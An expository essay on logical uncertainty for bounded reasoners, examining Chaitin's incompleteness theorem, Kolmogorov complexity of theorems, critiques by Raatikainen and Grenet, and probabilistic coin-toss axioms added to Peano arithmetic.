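# Logical uncertainty for bounded reasoners: knowing that one has proved a complex theorem, and what follows for decisions

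## What does a reasoner with limited time not know, even when it knows the axioms?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A mathematician may know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether they settle the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A programmer who has read every line of a program may still not know what it will print. Both lack time, memory or the right argument, rather than information in the ordinary sense. Philosophers and logicians have written about this kind of ignorance since at least the mid-twentieth century, largely because the usual theories of knowledge and probability do not allow for it.

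Empirical uncertainty is about how the world is, while logical uncertainty is about what follows from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that she did not see. She cannot resolve this by thinking and has to look at the coin. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and she has not worked it out. In that case she can find the answer by calculation, without any new observation. Most practical situations involve both kinds of uncertainty. A poker player who does not know her opponent's cards is empirically uncertain. If she knows the rules but has not worked out which hands those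 cards could make, she is also logically uncertain.

### Theories, proofs and the list of all theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference, both of a kind that a mechanical procedure can recognise. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier formulas by one of the rules, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Let T be a fixed theory of this kind that is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. Induction contributes infinitely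 many axioms, one for each formula that expresses a property, but a program can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so a short program can list every theorem of T. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, tests whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of those that pass. Anyone who knows the axioms could write this program, so in a sense she already has all the theorems, but she lacks the program's output. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and 100 symbols is very short for a proof. People and good software search far more cleverly, but as shown below, no search method gives a general guarantee.

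Waiting for the list also has the defect that, although a theorem φ eventually appears, a reasoner could wait forever without finding out that φ is not a theorem. If T were complete, meaning that it proved or refuted every sentence of its language, the reasoner could wait until either φ or its negation appeared. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent T in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some sentence of its language neither proved nor refuted, or "independent" of T. His second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent T with slightly more arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Both results are relative to T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that they do not show that some truths are unprovable by any means, since another system always proves the missing sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom.

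Most of what a bounded reasoner doesn't know, though, could be settled from its axioms with enough time, so incompleteness isn't the reason it doesn't know. A routine calculation gives the 87,653rd digit of π, for example, and the axioms also settle much harder problems.

### Logical omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, give the examples of finding a strategy that never loses at chess and factoring the product of two very large primes. The rules of chess and the product itself contain all the information these tasks require, but neither humans nor computers can carry them out. The standard formal models of knowledge nevertheless imply that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows the strategy.

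These models go back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, and in them KA means "the agent knows that A". Nearly all of them adopt two principles. The first is that an agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. The second is that an agent knows every statement that is valid in the logic. Together, these modest-looking principles imply that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Suppose the agent knows A, and B follows from A by a chain of steps. However long the chain is, "A implies B" is valid, so the agent knows it by the second principle and therefore knows B by the first. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and Hintikka himself noticed the problem.

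Logicians have tried to avoid logical omniscience by restricting an agent's knowledge to the sentences on an explicit list, to facts it is aware of, or to what a given set of algorithms can compute. Artemov and Kuznets find that these filters usually either make the agent too irrational to take even a simple reasoning step or keep enough of the old principles to make it omniscient again. The filters also make it hard to explain why an adult can master tic-tac-toe but not chess, when the two games differ, for this purpose, mainly in the size of the search. Artemov and Kuznets think the trouble arises because any inference, however complex, is made up of steps simple enough for a rational agent. Restricting the kinds of step the agent can take therefore gives no natural stopping point, and the limit has to be on how much work the whole chain requires. Duc had earlier moved in this direction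 with a series of knowledge operators, each labeled with a number of reasoning steps sufficient to reach the knowledge, though according to Artemov and Kuznets the project remained unfinished.

Probability theory might seem to offer a way out, because it was made for degrees of confidence. In fact it has the same problem in a sharper form. A coherent assignment of probabilities, one that obeys the usual laws, must satisfy

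P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B.

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem, as is every true claim of this sort. Any statement implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and P(φ) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and φ probability 0. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain whether the digit is a 7 before it has calculated anything. It is likewise certain of every theorem of T once the axioms have probability 1.

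Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) states the underlying rule that if H implies E, then the probability of E given H is 1, provided that H is not itself almost impossible. Good adds that once a probability has reached 0 or 1, no further evidence can change it, unless that evidence was almost impossible to begin with. Together, these imply that a coherent reasoner can learn nothing from a proof, since it was already certain of the result. But mathematicians do learn from proofs, and not only about the theorem proved. Garrabrant and colleagues report that when Yitang Zhang established a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which Zhang had not proved.

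Two responses from 1967 still shape the discussion. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Leonard Savage with an early version of the demand that a reasoner who cannot compute a remote digit of π should give each of the ten values a probability of about one in ten. Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the inequality above until the reasoner has proved the implication. He had a good reason for thinking this permissible. The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent reasoner is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that it considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. But "whatever happens" should cover every possibility the reasoner cannot yet rule out. Someone who has not done the calculation can rule out neither an even digit nor an odd one, although one of the two is logically impossible.

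Some philosophers reply that omniscience is a requirement on ideal reasoners, and that real ones fall short of it. They may be right, but being told to be certain of the right answer is little help to a reasoner with a deadline. Hacking's relaxation is more helpful because it allows the reasoner to be unsure, but it doesn't specify how unsure the reasoner should be. The search for a principled way to set that number led, among other things, to logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues model on a market in bets about sentences.

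### Complexity, proof length and strength of axioms

People loosely call some theorems "complex" or "deep" and others "simple", depending on how hard they are to prove. These words can refer to at least three different quantities, which vary almost independently.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. If the bits come from coin tosses instead, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. Changing the programming language changes C(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A sentence is also a string, so its complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant. A short sentence therefore always has low complexity, even if it is very hard to prove.

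Most strings are nearly as complex as their length allows, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are also bit strings, so at most 2^(n−c) − 1 of them are shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. So at most a fraction 2^(−c) of all n-bit strings have complexity below n − c. With c = 10, this is fewer than one string in a thousand, and with c = 20, fewer than one in a million.

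Proof length is the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a sentence in T. Unlike complexity, it depends on the theory. The strength of the axioms concerns which theories can prove the sentence at all. PA may be enough, or the proof may need a stronger theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory.

A sentence can be complex without needing a long proof. For example, if x is a random million-bit number written in binary, the sentence "x = x" is complex, because a tiny program could extract x from it, so a short description of the sentence would give a short description of x. The proof is a single application of the law that everything equals itself. It is long only because it has to include x, and it is hardly longer than the sentence.

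Conversely, a short theorem may have only very long proofs. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by computing f(n) and checking every string up to that length. But no program can do this for all sentences, because every consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic is undecidable. So no such f exists. For any computable function of n, such as 2 to the power 2^n, T has theorems of n symbols whose shortest proofs are longer than that. There are infinitely many of them, because the program could handle a finite number with a table of exceptions. Better search methods therefore can't solve the problem in general, since a bounded reasoner may be unable even to write the proof down.

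Short sentences can also be independent, as in the well-known case of Goodstein's theorem. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same form. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts one, the next replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts one, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, but the theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. PA can still prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, if only by writing out every step.

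Joining sentences with "and" fills in the remaining combinations. In the table, x is the random million-bit string, and A is a short theorem of PA whose shortest proof is far longer than x.

| Sentence | Complexity | Shortest proof in PA | Axioms that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | low | short | much less than PA |
| x = x | high | barely longer than the sentence | logic alone |
| A | low | very long | PA |
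| A, and x = x | high | very long | PA |
| Goodstein's theorem | low | none | more than PA |
| Goodstein's theorem, and x = x | high | none | more than PA |

Stronger axioms can shorten a proof. For example, anyone who adopts Goodstein's theorem as an axiom can prove it in one line. So a short proof is evidence that a theorem is easy only if one also knows what the axioms already contained.

### Four things that "it knows" can mean

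Suppose an agent, either a person or a program, finds a long string and runs a proof checker on it, and the checker accepts the string as a valid proof in T of a sentence φ. Saying that the agent knows it has proved a complex theorem combines several claims that need different support.

The agent may know that φ has a proof in T, and it has strong grounds for this because it has the proof in hand. If φ has a proof in T, and T contains enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs, then T also proves the sentence "φ has a proof in T". This partly meets Hintikka's requirement that someone who knows something should also know that she knows it, which Garrabrant and colleagues include among the marks of good reasoning.

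A reasoner that knows φ has a proof in T may be entitled to infer φ itself and act on it. Logicians call this step reflection. It needs a defence because it assumes that what T proves is true, and Löb's theorem sharply limits how much of that assumption T can prove.

An agent that has checked a proof may still doubt whether the check was free of error. A proof checker is a mathematical procedure, but the agent's run of it was a physical event in a machine or a head, where a memory fault or a misread symbol could have produced the same verdict. This doubt is empirical uncertainty, like the doubt about the coin. The agent can reduce it by checking again or using other hardware. Proving a theorem in T about what the procedure outputs would not remove the doubt, because the agent would have to check that proof too.

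Finally, the agent may know that φ is complex, which does not follow from any of the other kinds of knowledge. A short program that prints a string is enough to show that the string has low complexity, but showing that C(φ) is greater than n requires ruling out every program of n bits or fewer, including those that have run for a very long time and might still print φ. Chaitin's theorem puts a fixed ceiling, which depends on T and the programming language, on the values of n for which T can prove any statement of this form. So an agent may have a correct proof of "x = x" for a string x far more complex than that ceiling, and be right to rely on it, without having a proof in T of how complex the sentence is.

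## Can a theorem be more complex than the axioms that prove it?

A theorem can very easily be more complex than the axioms that prove it, since "x = x" is a theorem however complex the string x is. The limit that Chaitin (1974) established in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* applies only to proofs that particular strings are complex. Readers have often conflated these two facts, partly because of a slogan Chaitin attached to his theorem.

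### Chaitin's theorem and its proof

Suppose T has enough arithmetic to represent a program's run step by step. By Chaitin's theorem, there is a number L, the Chaitin bound, such that T proves no statement of the form "C(x) is greater than n" for any string x and any n above L. Infinitely many of these statements are true, since for any n, only finitely many strings have complexity n or less.

Chaitin modelled the proof on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the least natural number that nobody can define in under a hundred words" seems to define that number in thirteen words. The paradox arises because the word "define" is vague. Chaitin turned it into a theorem by replacing "define" with something exact, a proof in T about complexity.

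Suppose someone writes a program that takes a number k and searches T's proofs, shortest first. When it finds a proof whose last line is "C(x) is greater than k", for any string x, it prints x and stops. If there is no such proof, it runs forever. The program must contain a proof checker for T, including T's axioms and rules, but its length does not depend on k. Suppose it is 10,000 bits long.

When k is 10,100, it has 14 binary digits, and another 14 bits (thirteen 0s and a 1) specify how many digits the machine should read. The program and its number together take 10,028 bits. If T proved "C(x) is greater than 10,100" for some string x, the search would eventually find such a proof and print the string in it, y. C(y) would then be at most 10,028, but T would have proved that C(y) is greater than 10,100.

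Chaitin assumed that T proves only true statements about complexity, which makes the contradiction immediate. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a version that assumes only that T is consistent. The run that prints y is a finite computation, so T can prove that a program of 10,028 bits prints y. T would then prove both that C(y) is greater than 10,100 and that it is not.

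With c bits in place of 10,000, the same contradiction arises whenever

c + 2 log₂ k + 2 ≤ k.

This holds for every large enough k because the logarithm grows so slowly. In the example, the contradiction already appears at k = 10,028, so we can take L = 10,028.

The 10,000 bits is only an illustration, but real values of L are not enormous. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a rough estimate of 131,072 when the programs are Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on a tape. For Python programs the estimate is well under 10,000. The chapter's example is a film of the observable universe for its first billion years, at the resolution of single atoms. Surely no Python program of under ten kilobytes could generate it, but the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot prove this.

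T can still prove that complex strings exist. For example, PA can prove, by the counting argument given earlier, that at least one string of 10,029 bits has complexity above 10,028, but it can't prove this of any particular string.

In 2010 Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz derived Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from this situation. Suppose that exactly one of the 10,029-bit strings had complexity above 10,028. Then one could run all the shorter programs until they had printed every other string, and the one left over would provably be complex, which Chaitin's theorem forbids. So there must be at least two. If there were exactly two, the same procedure would identify both, so there must be at least three. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that all the strings are complex, including the string of 10,029 zeros, which a short program can print. The argument fails because Chaitin's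 theorem rules out such proofs in PA only if PA is consistent. If PA could prove its own consistency, the whole argument could be carried out within PA, which would then prove a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Chaitin also found a limit on what n bits of axioms can prove about complexity. For a fixed programming language, there is a constant c, the same for all theories, such that n bits of axioms can never prove that a string has complexity greater than n + c. He found a single axiom of about n bits that nearly reaches this limit. It has the form "exactly h programs of at most n bits halt", with the correct number for h. Given this axiom, one can run all programs of at most n bits until h of them have halted. The others never will, so any string not output by then has complexity greater than n, though the proofs are enormously long.

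### Ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem

Chaitin (1982), in *Godel's Theorem and Information*, drew a much broader moral. He wanted to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. *On Chaitin’s Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) puts the principle in symbols, with W for weight:

if T proves ψ, then W(T) ≥ W(ψ).

If weight means Kolmogorov complexity, this is false. A fairly short program prints the axioms of PA, but "x = x" is far more complex when x is the random million-bit string used earlier. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), use the example "n + 1 = 1 + n" and explain that no threshold would help, because only finitely many sentences have complexity below any given number, whereas a theory has infinitely many theorems. They point out that Chaitin had discussed this example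 himself, which some of his critics apparently did not know.

A few thousand bits of axioms can yield a million-bit theorem. A short program can list every theorem, but specifying a particular one can take many more bits. For "x = x", the extra bits are those needed to specify x.

Complexity also cannot explain why Chaitin's own sentences are unprovable. For the same random string x, the sentences "x = x" and "C(x) is greater than 10,100" each consist of x and a few other symbols, so their complexities are almost equal. Both are true, but in the example above T proves only the first, because it has no way to rule out all the short programs that might print x.

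In a more careful version of the slogan, which Calude and Jürgensen quote in a footnote, Chaitin said that one cannot prove a theorem more complex than the axioms "*and know* that one has done it". This is much closer to what he had proved. It follows from his theorem if "know" means "prove in T" and one allows for the constant c.

### Measuring complexity against length

Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the original slogan by changing the measure. A long sentence such as "x = x" seems simple despite its high complexity, because nothing about it is complicated apart from its length. They therefore subtract the length:

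δ(x) = H(x) − |x|.

Here |x| is the number of symbols in x, and H is a variant of C restricted to programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. For "x = x" both terms grow together, and their difference stays bounded.

Formulas use more than two symbols, so the full definition also has to convert them to bits. Let Q be the number of symbols in the alphabet, and let g be a Gödel numbering, a computable rule that gives each formula its own binary code. Calude and Jürgensen subtracted log₂ Q, rounded up, for each symbol. Grenet, in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2010), found that this was a mistake and rounded only once, at the end:

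δ_g(u) = H(g(u)) − ⌈log₂ Q · |u|⌉.

The difference matters because rounding errors add up. With 15 symbols, log₂ Q is about 3.907, so rounding it to 4 subtracts 93 bits too many for every thousand symbols. A random string would then score lower as it got longer.

Using this measure, Calude and Jürgensen proved that for any theory that is strong enough for arithmetic and proves only true arithmetical sentences, there is a number N such that no theorem of the theory has δ_g above N. This is because one can describe any formula by writing it out in full and adding an end marker, so its complexity exceeds its length by at most a constant.

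But that argument doesn't depend on the formula being a theorem. In his version of the proof, Grenet remarks that the bound holds for all well-formed formulas, so it holds for "1 + 1 = 3" as well as "1 + 1 = 2". It also covers Chaitin's sentences about high complexity, since they are well-formed formulas, although Calude and Jürgensen offer them as examples of true sentences above the bound. The repaired slogan is true, but it doesn't help explain why some sentences are provable and others are not.

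Their result about probabilities has a related problem. They argue that, as n grows, the proportion of n-symbol strings that are theorems tends to zero, while the proportion that are true sentences stays above some positive number. The first claim follows from the bound on δ_g, because few long strings have a low score. But the bound covers all well-formed formulas, so the proportion of strings that are sentences must also tend to zero, and so must the proportion that are true sentences. To support the second claim, they let any string of symbols appear inside a sentence as x, and the bound would fail in a language that permitted this. The two claims therefore can't both hold for the same language.

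Grenet then asked which other measures would work. He calls a measure acceptable if it meets three conditions. First, each theory must have an upper limit on the scores of its theorems. Second, for any fixed limit, the proportion of n-symbol strings that score below it must tend to zero as n grows, which excludes trivial measures such as one that scores every string zero. Third, changing the Gödel numbering must alter scores by at most a constant.

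| Measure | Theorems have bounded scores | Most long strings score high | Gödel numbering hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | no | yes | yes |
| H divided by length | yes | no | yes |
| H divided by the logarithm of length | no | yes | yes |
| δ_g | yes | yes | yes |

H divided by length fails because it is bounded for all strings, so it cannot distinguish anything. Grenet shows that dividing by the logarithm of the length also fails, using formulas that begin with k quantifiers, each "for all" or "there exists", and then state that every variable equals itself. There are 2^k of these formulas, all provable and all the same length, and there are too few short programs to give them all low complexity. He proves that dividing by any other computable function of length fails as well. He also shows that a linear combination of H and length can be acceptable only if it subtracts between half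 the length and the whole length.

None of the three conditions requires any unprovable sentence to score above the limit for theorems. A measure can therefore be acceptable in Grenet's sense without helping to determine what a theory can prove. Grenet leaves open, as do Calude and Jürgensen, whether any independent sentences have low δ_g. Because δ_g is bounded above for all well-formed formulas, every independent sentence has a δ_g below a fixed number.

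### Does L measure the strength of a theory?

Many writers also concluded from Chaitin's theorem that the complexity of a theory's axioms measures its power and that L reflects this complexity, so a stronger theory should have a higher L. In 1989 Michiel van Lambalgen objected that there was little evidence for this. There are infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and set theory that share the lowest possible value of L, and nobody knew whether set theory's value was higher than PA's. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) reports these objections and argues that the last question has no definite answer until one fixes a programming language, because L depends on how one numbers the programs.

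To show this, Raatikainen constructs numberings that raise or lower L. He measures a string's complexity by the number of the first program that prints it, instead of by that program's length. To make L zero, he puts at position zero a program that searches for a proof in T that some string has complexity above zero, and prints the string if it finds one. The program has to refer to the numbering in which it comes first, but Kleene's fixed-point theorem, a standard theorem about self-reference, guarantees that such a program exists. If T proved that any string had complexity above zero, the program would print that string, making its complexity zero and the theorem false. When T is ZFC, every weaker theory also has L = 0 in this numbering, down to fragments of arithmetic much weaker than PA.

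To make L huge, he gives number 1 to a program that prints T's axioms, so the axioms have complexity 1. He gives numbers 2 through n, for any n he likes, to programs that obviously do nothing, and number n + 1 to a program that prints "1". T easily proves that the idle programs print nothing, so it proves that the string "1" has complexity above n.

These numberings are artificial, as Raatikainen admits. They are consistent with the rule that changing the programming language alters complexity by at most a constant, because the constant can be arbitrarily large and L can shift by that much. But he also has arguments that don't depend on them. Adding many definitions to a theory makes its axioms more complex but doesn't let it prove anything new about the original subject, so L doesn't change. Complex axioms can also be very weak. A long list of statements of the form "n = n", for a set of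 numbers with no simple pattern, can be enormously complex, but all of them follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

To prove that C(x) is greater than n, T has to show that no program of at most n bits prints x. T can follow any program that halts to its end, so the difficulty comes from programs that never halt although T cannot prove this. Raatikainen concludes that the smallest such program determines L. This is slightly too strong, since T may be able to prove that a program never prints x without proving whether it halts. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in T and prints 0 if it finds one will never print 5. But his main point still holds. Adding true axioms that certain small programs never halt to a weak theory of arithmetic can raise its L above that of second-order arithmetic, a theory strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics,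 while the weak theory still proves hardly any mathematics.

Chaitin does not seem to have published a reply to this paper. Raatikainen (2001), in *Chaitin*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, recalls a short e-mail exchange in which he found Chaitin's answer unsatisfying and at odds with the theory of computable functions. A few days later, in *Re: Chaitin* (2001), he answered a defence by another member, Joe Shipman. Shipman thought Chaitin's approach was by far the easiest way to establish incompleteness, and valued the idea that a theory's strength ultimately depends on its information content. Raatikainen disagreed with both points, since a rigorous version of Chaitin's proof has to encode programs as well as formulas, whereas Gödel's needs only formulas. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, examined a more promising defence of Chaitin's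 claims, based on later extensions of the theorem, and concluded that it fails too. He suggests reading the theorem as a trade-off in which a strong enough definition of randomness leaves us unable to certify that anything is random.

I think the critics are right about strength, but Chaitin's inequality still holds. For a fixed programming language, a theory with n bits of axioms has an L of at most n + c. A high L therefore requires many bits of axioms, though having that many doesn't guarantee a high L or a strong theory.

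### Simple questions that ZFC cannot settle

Some simple sentences are impossible to prove, even though some complex ones are trivial. Chaitin's 1974 paper shows that for any theory with n bits of axioms that proves only true statements about halting, there is a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, such that the theory proves neither that it halts nor that it doesn't. If a theory settled the question for all programs up to some length, one could use it to find which of them halt, run those to the end, collect everything they print, and name the first string missing from the collection. That string would provably have complexity greater than the chosen length, which can't happen once the length is above L.

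Mathematicians have built explicit examples for ZFC. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. Stefan O'Rear then reduced this to 748 states, Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023, and later machines are smaller still. O'Rear's machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. Ruling out a false proof in ZFC that the machine halts requires the slightly stronger assumption that ZFC proves no false statements about programs halting.

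A machine with 745 states and two symbols can be described in a little over two kilobytes. For each state and each symbol it might read, its table lists a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. That takes 1 + 1 + 10 bits for each of 1,490 entries, or 17,880 bits in all. The sentence "this machine never halts" therefore has a complexity of at most about 18,000 bits. If x is a random million-bit string, the sentence "x = x" is more than fifty times as complex, but its proof takes one step.

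Simple theorems also often need more complex axioms. Chaitin described some mathematical truths as "true for no reason" because no simpler principles imply them. In an *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen replied that many beautifully simple theorems would then count as true for no reason, since mathematicians can prove them only from more complex axioms.

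## Can an agent tell that a theorem it has proved is complex?

Chaitin's slogan, stated carefully, was that nobody can prove a theorem more complex than the axioms and also know that it is more complex. Whether this is right depends on where the agent got the theorem and on what counts as knowing. An agent that works only from its own program can hardly produce a theorem much more complex than that program in any feasible amount of time. If it can also toss a coin, it can easily produce such a theorem and be almost certain that it has done so, but it still can't prove that the theorem is that complex.

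### An agent with no input

Suppose an agent runs a fixed program that searches for proofs in T and prints theorems as it finds them. The agent has no sensors and no source of random numbers. Our own short derivation shows, using only the definition of complexity, that there is a limit to how complex its theorems can become.

Everything the agent prints follows from its program, so the program and a step number t are enough to recover whatever it printed at step t. One runs the program for t steps and copies out the result. Let p be the length in bits of the agent's program together with these instructions. For t of at least 2, a string x that the agent prints at step t then satisfies

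C(x) ≤ p + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 5.

Most of the extra bits encode t in binary, and the rest mark where t ends. Suppose the agent has run for 10^30 steps. A computer running at a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed less than a two-thousandth of that. The number 10^30 has 100 binary digits, and 14 more bits can specify that length, so nothing the agent has printed has complexity above p + 114. After 10^120 steps, the step number has 399 binary digits and specifying its length takes another 18 bits, so the limit is p + 417.

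The agent can therefore print theorems more complex than its own program, but only by a few hundred bits in any run that could really happen. Suppose p is 12,000, slightly more than the 10,000 bits of the proof-searching program in the earlier example. The agent would almost certainly have to reach a step whose number has nearly 300,000 decimal digits to print "x = x" for a random million-bit string x.

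T can prove the inequality for all t at once, and the proof is short because the construction is always the same. To apply it to a particular theorem, the agent needs to know when it printed that theorem, which it can read from a clock or prove in T by retracing the run, though that proof will be about as long as the run. If L is 10,028, as in the earlier example, T can prove that a theorem printed in the first 10^30 steps has complexity at most 12,114, but it can't prove that the complexity is above 10,028, even if it is.

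The agent can still prove facts about its theorems as a group. If it has printed 2^100 different theorems, the earlier counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand have complexity below 90. So complexity grows with running time, but very slowly.

### Tossing a coin 20,000 times

Now suppose the agent tosses a coin 20,000 times, records the results as a string x, and proves "x = x". By the same counting argument, the chance that C(x) is below 19,000 is less than 2^(−1000), or about one in 10^301. The sentence is about as complex as x, and the program that contains all of T's axioms and rules is only 10,000 bits long, so the agent has almost certainly proved a theorem whose complexity is nearly twice the length of that program.

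T cannot prove that C(x) is at least 19,000, because 19,000 is far above L. It can prove that fewer than one in 2^1000 of all 20,000-bit strings have complexity below 19,000. To apply this to x, the agent has to assume that fair coin flips produced x. Its remaining doubt is therefore mostly empirical, since the coin may have been biased or a memory fault may have overwritten half the string with zeros. Either is far more likely than fair flips producing a string with complexity below 19,000, which has a probability below one in 10^301.

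The agent's confidence depends on how it got the string, and it could not get the same confidence by studying the string alone. The first 20,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program prints them. The agent could also mistake x for a random string if its "coin" is really software that stretches a secret 256-bit number into 20,000 bits. Then C(x) is at most a little over 256 bits plus the length of that software, however irregular x looks.

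So the agent does not know that its theorem is complex if "know" means "prove in T", but it does know if "know" means having good grounds for near certainty, and in that sense the slogan is false.

### Adding coin-toss statements as axioms

If the agent is practically certain that C(x) is at least 19,000 but T can't prove it, the agent could adopt that statement as a new axiom. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) shows what a reasoner would gain by adding such axioms to PA.

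The reasoner starts with an error budget ε, the total probability of error that it is willing to neglect. It tosses a coin n times to get a string x, adds the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − c", and subtracts 2^(−c) from the budget, because the axiom has at most that probability of being false. It can repeat this with new strings until the budget runs out. With a budget of one in a million and c = 30, each axiom uses about one in a billion, so the reasoner can add about a thousand of them.

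The method also works for properties other than complexity. Suppose the reasoner has proved that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a property R. It can then pick a member m at random, add "m has R" as an axiom, and add δ to its running bound on the chance of error. Ordinary deductions don't increase this bound, and the reasoner can use earlier random axioms to justify later ones. Bienvenu and colleagues call a complete plan of this kind a proof strategy. It forms a tree that branches wherever the reasoner makes a random choice, and each run follows one path.

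They first prove that the method is safe, meaning that the probability that a run ends with any false statement is at most the budget ε. So if a strategy has a probability greater than ε of proving some fixed statement φ, then φ is true. If φ were false, every run that proved it would contain a false statement, and such runs have a total probability of at most ε.

The next theorem makes the method look useless, because if a strategy has a probability greater than ε of proving φ, then PA proves φ without any new axioms.

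The proof is easiest to follow for a single coin-toss axiom, such as "C(x) ≥ 19,000" for a string x of 20,000 bits. Call x helpful if PA plus this axiom proves φ. For each helpful x, PA alone proves "if C(x) ≥ 19,000, then φ". Suppose there are at least 2^19,000 helpful strings. PA can prove that fewer than 2^19,000 strings have complexity below 19,000, so it can prove that at least one helpful string has complexity at least 19,000. The proof doesn't identify which one, but φ follows in every case, so PA proves φ.

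So if PA does not prove φ, fewer than 2^19,000 of the 2^20,000 strings are helpful. The coin produces one of them with a probability below 2^(−1000), which is exactly what the axiom cost. For a longer strategy, Bienvenu and colleagues work backwards from the ends of the tree. If the reasoner has a budget of δ left and its next random step costs τ, its chance of ever reaching a proof of φ is at most

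τ + (1 − τ)(δ − τ) ≤ δ.

Here τ bounds the chance that the next axiom is helpful, and δ − τ bounds the chance of success later if it isn't.

The theorem is about a statement that someone fixes in advance, so it doesn't conflict with the agent gaining an axiom that is almost certainly true and that PA can't prove. Nobody could have named that axiom beforehand, because the chance of getting that particular string was 2^(−20,000). The coin doesn't help with a question that someone already wanted to answer. For instance, PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, so no strategy with a budget of one in a million has more than a one-in-a-million chance of proving it.

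The coin can still save time, because PA's own proof of φ in the argument above has to combine the cases for 2^19,000 strings, whereas a reasoner that draws a helpful string needs only one. Bienvenu and colleagues define the length of a strategy as the length of its longest path. They show that if one could always replace a strategy with an ordinary proof only polynomially longer, then NP would equal PSPACE. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger, though nobody has proved it.

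The argument adapts a well-known method that lets a verifier with little computing power check the claims of a much more powerful prover. The claims are about formulas that apply "for all" and "there exists" to true-or-false variables. Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. At each stage, the prover writes out a polynomial in full and claims that it equals another polynomial, which has a long, indirect definition. The verifier compares the two at a random point r of a finite number system. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so if the system has about 2^61 elements, the statement "if they agree at r, they agree everywhere" is false for fewer than one r in 10^17.

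PA can prove this, so a reasoner can adopt the statement for a random r and accept the small risk that it is false. It then only has to show that the polynomials agree at r, which leads to a simpler claim of the same kind. Every true formula of this sort therefore has a short proof strategy. If every such formula also had a short ordinary proof, the problem would be in NP.

This probably matters more than the conservation result for a reasoner with a deadline. A proof in PA may be too long for the reasoner ever to write down, but a few coin tosses can give the reasoner a short argument with a negligible risk of error.

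### Which incompressible strings would help?

The coin-toss axioms are weak because they are about typical strings. Bienvenu and colleagues also asked what PA could prove if someone who already knew the truth chose the strings.

The relevant statements, called Π₁ statements, have the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is one, and so is the consistency of PA. Each Π₁ statement is equivalent to the claim that a program that searches for a counterexample never halts. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that adding every true statement of the form "C(x) is greater than n" to PA gives a theory that proves every true Π₁ statement.

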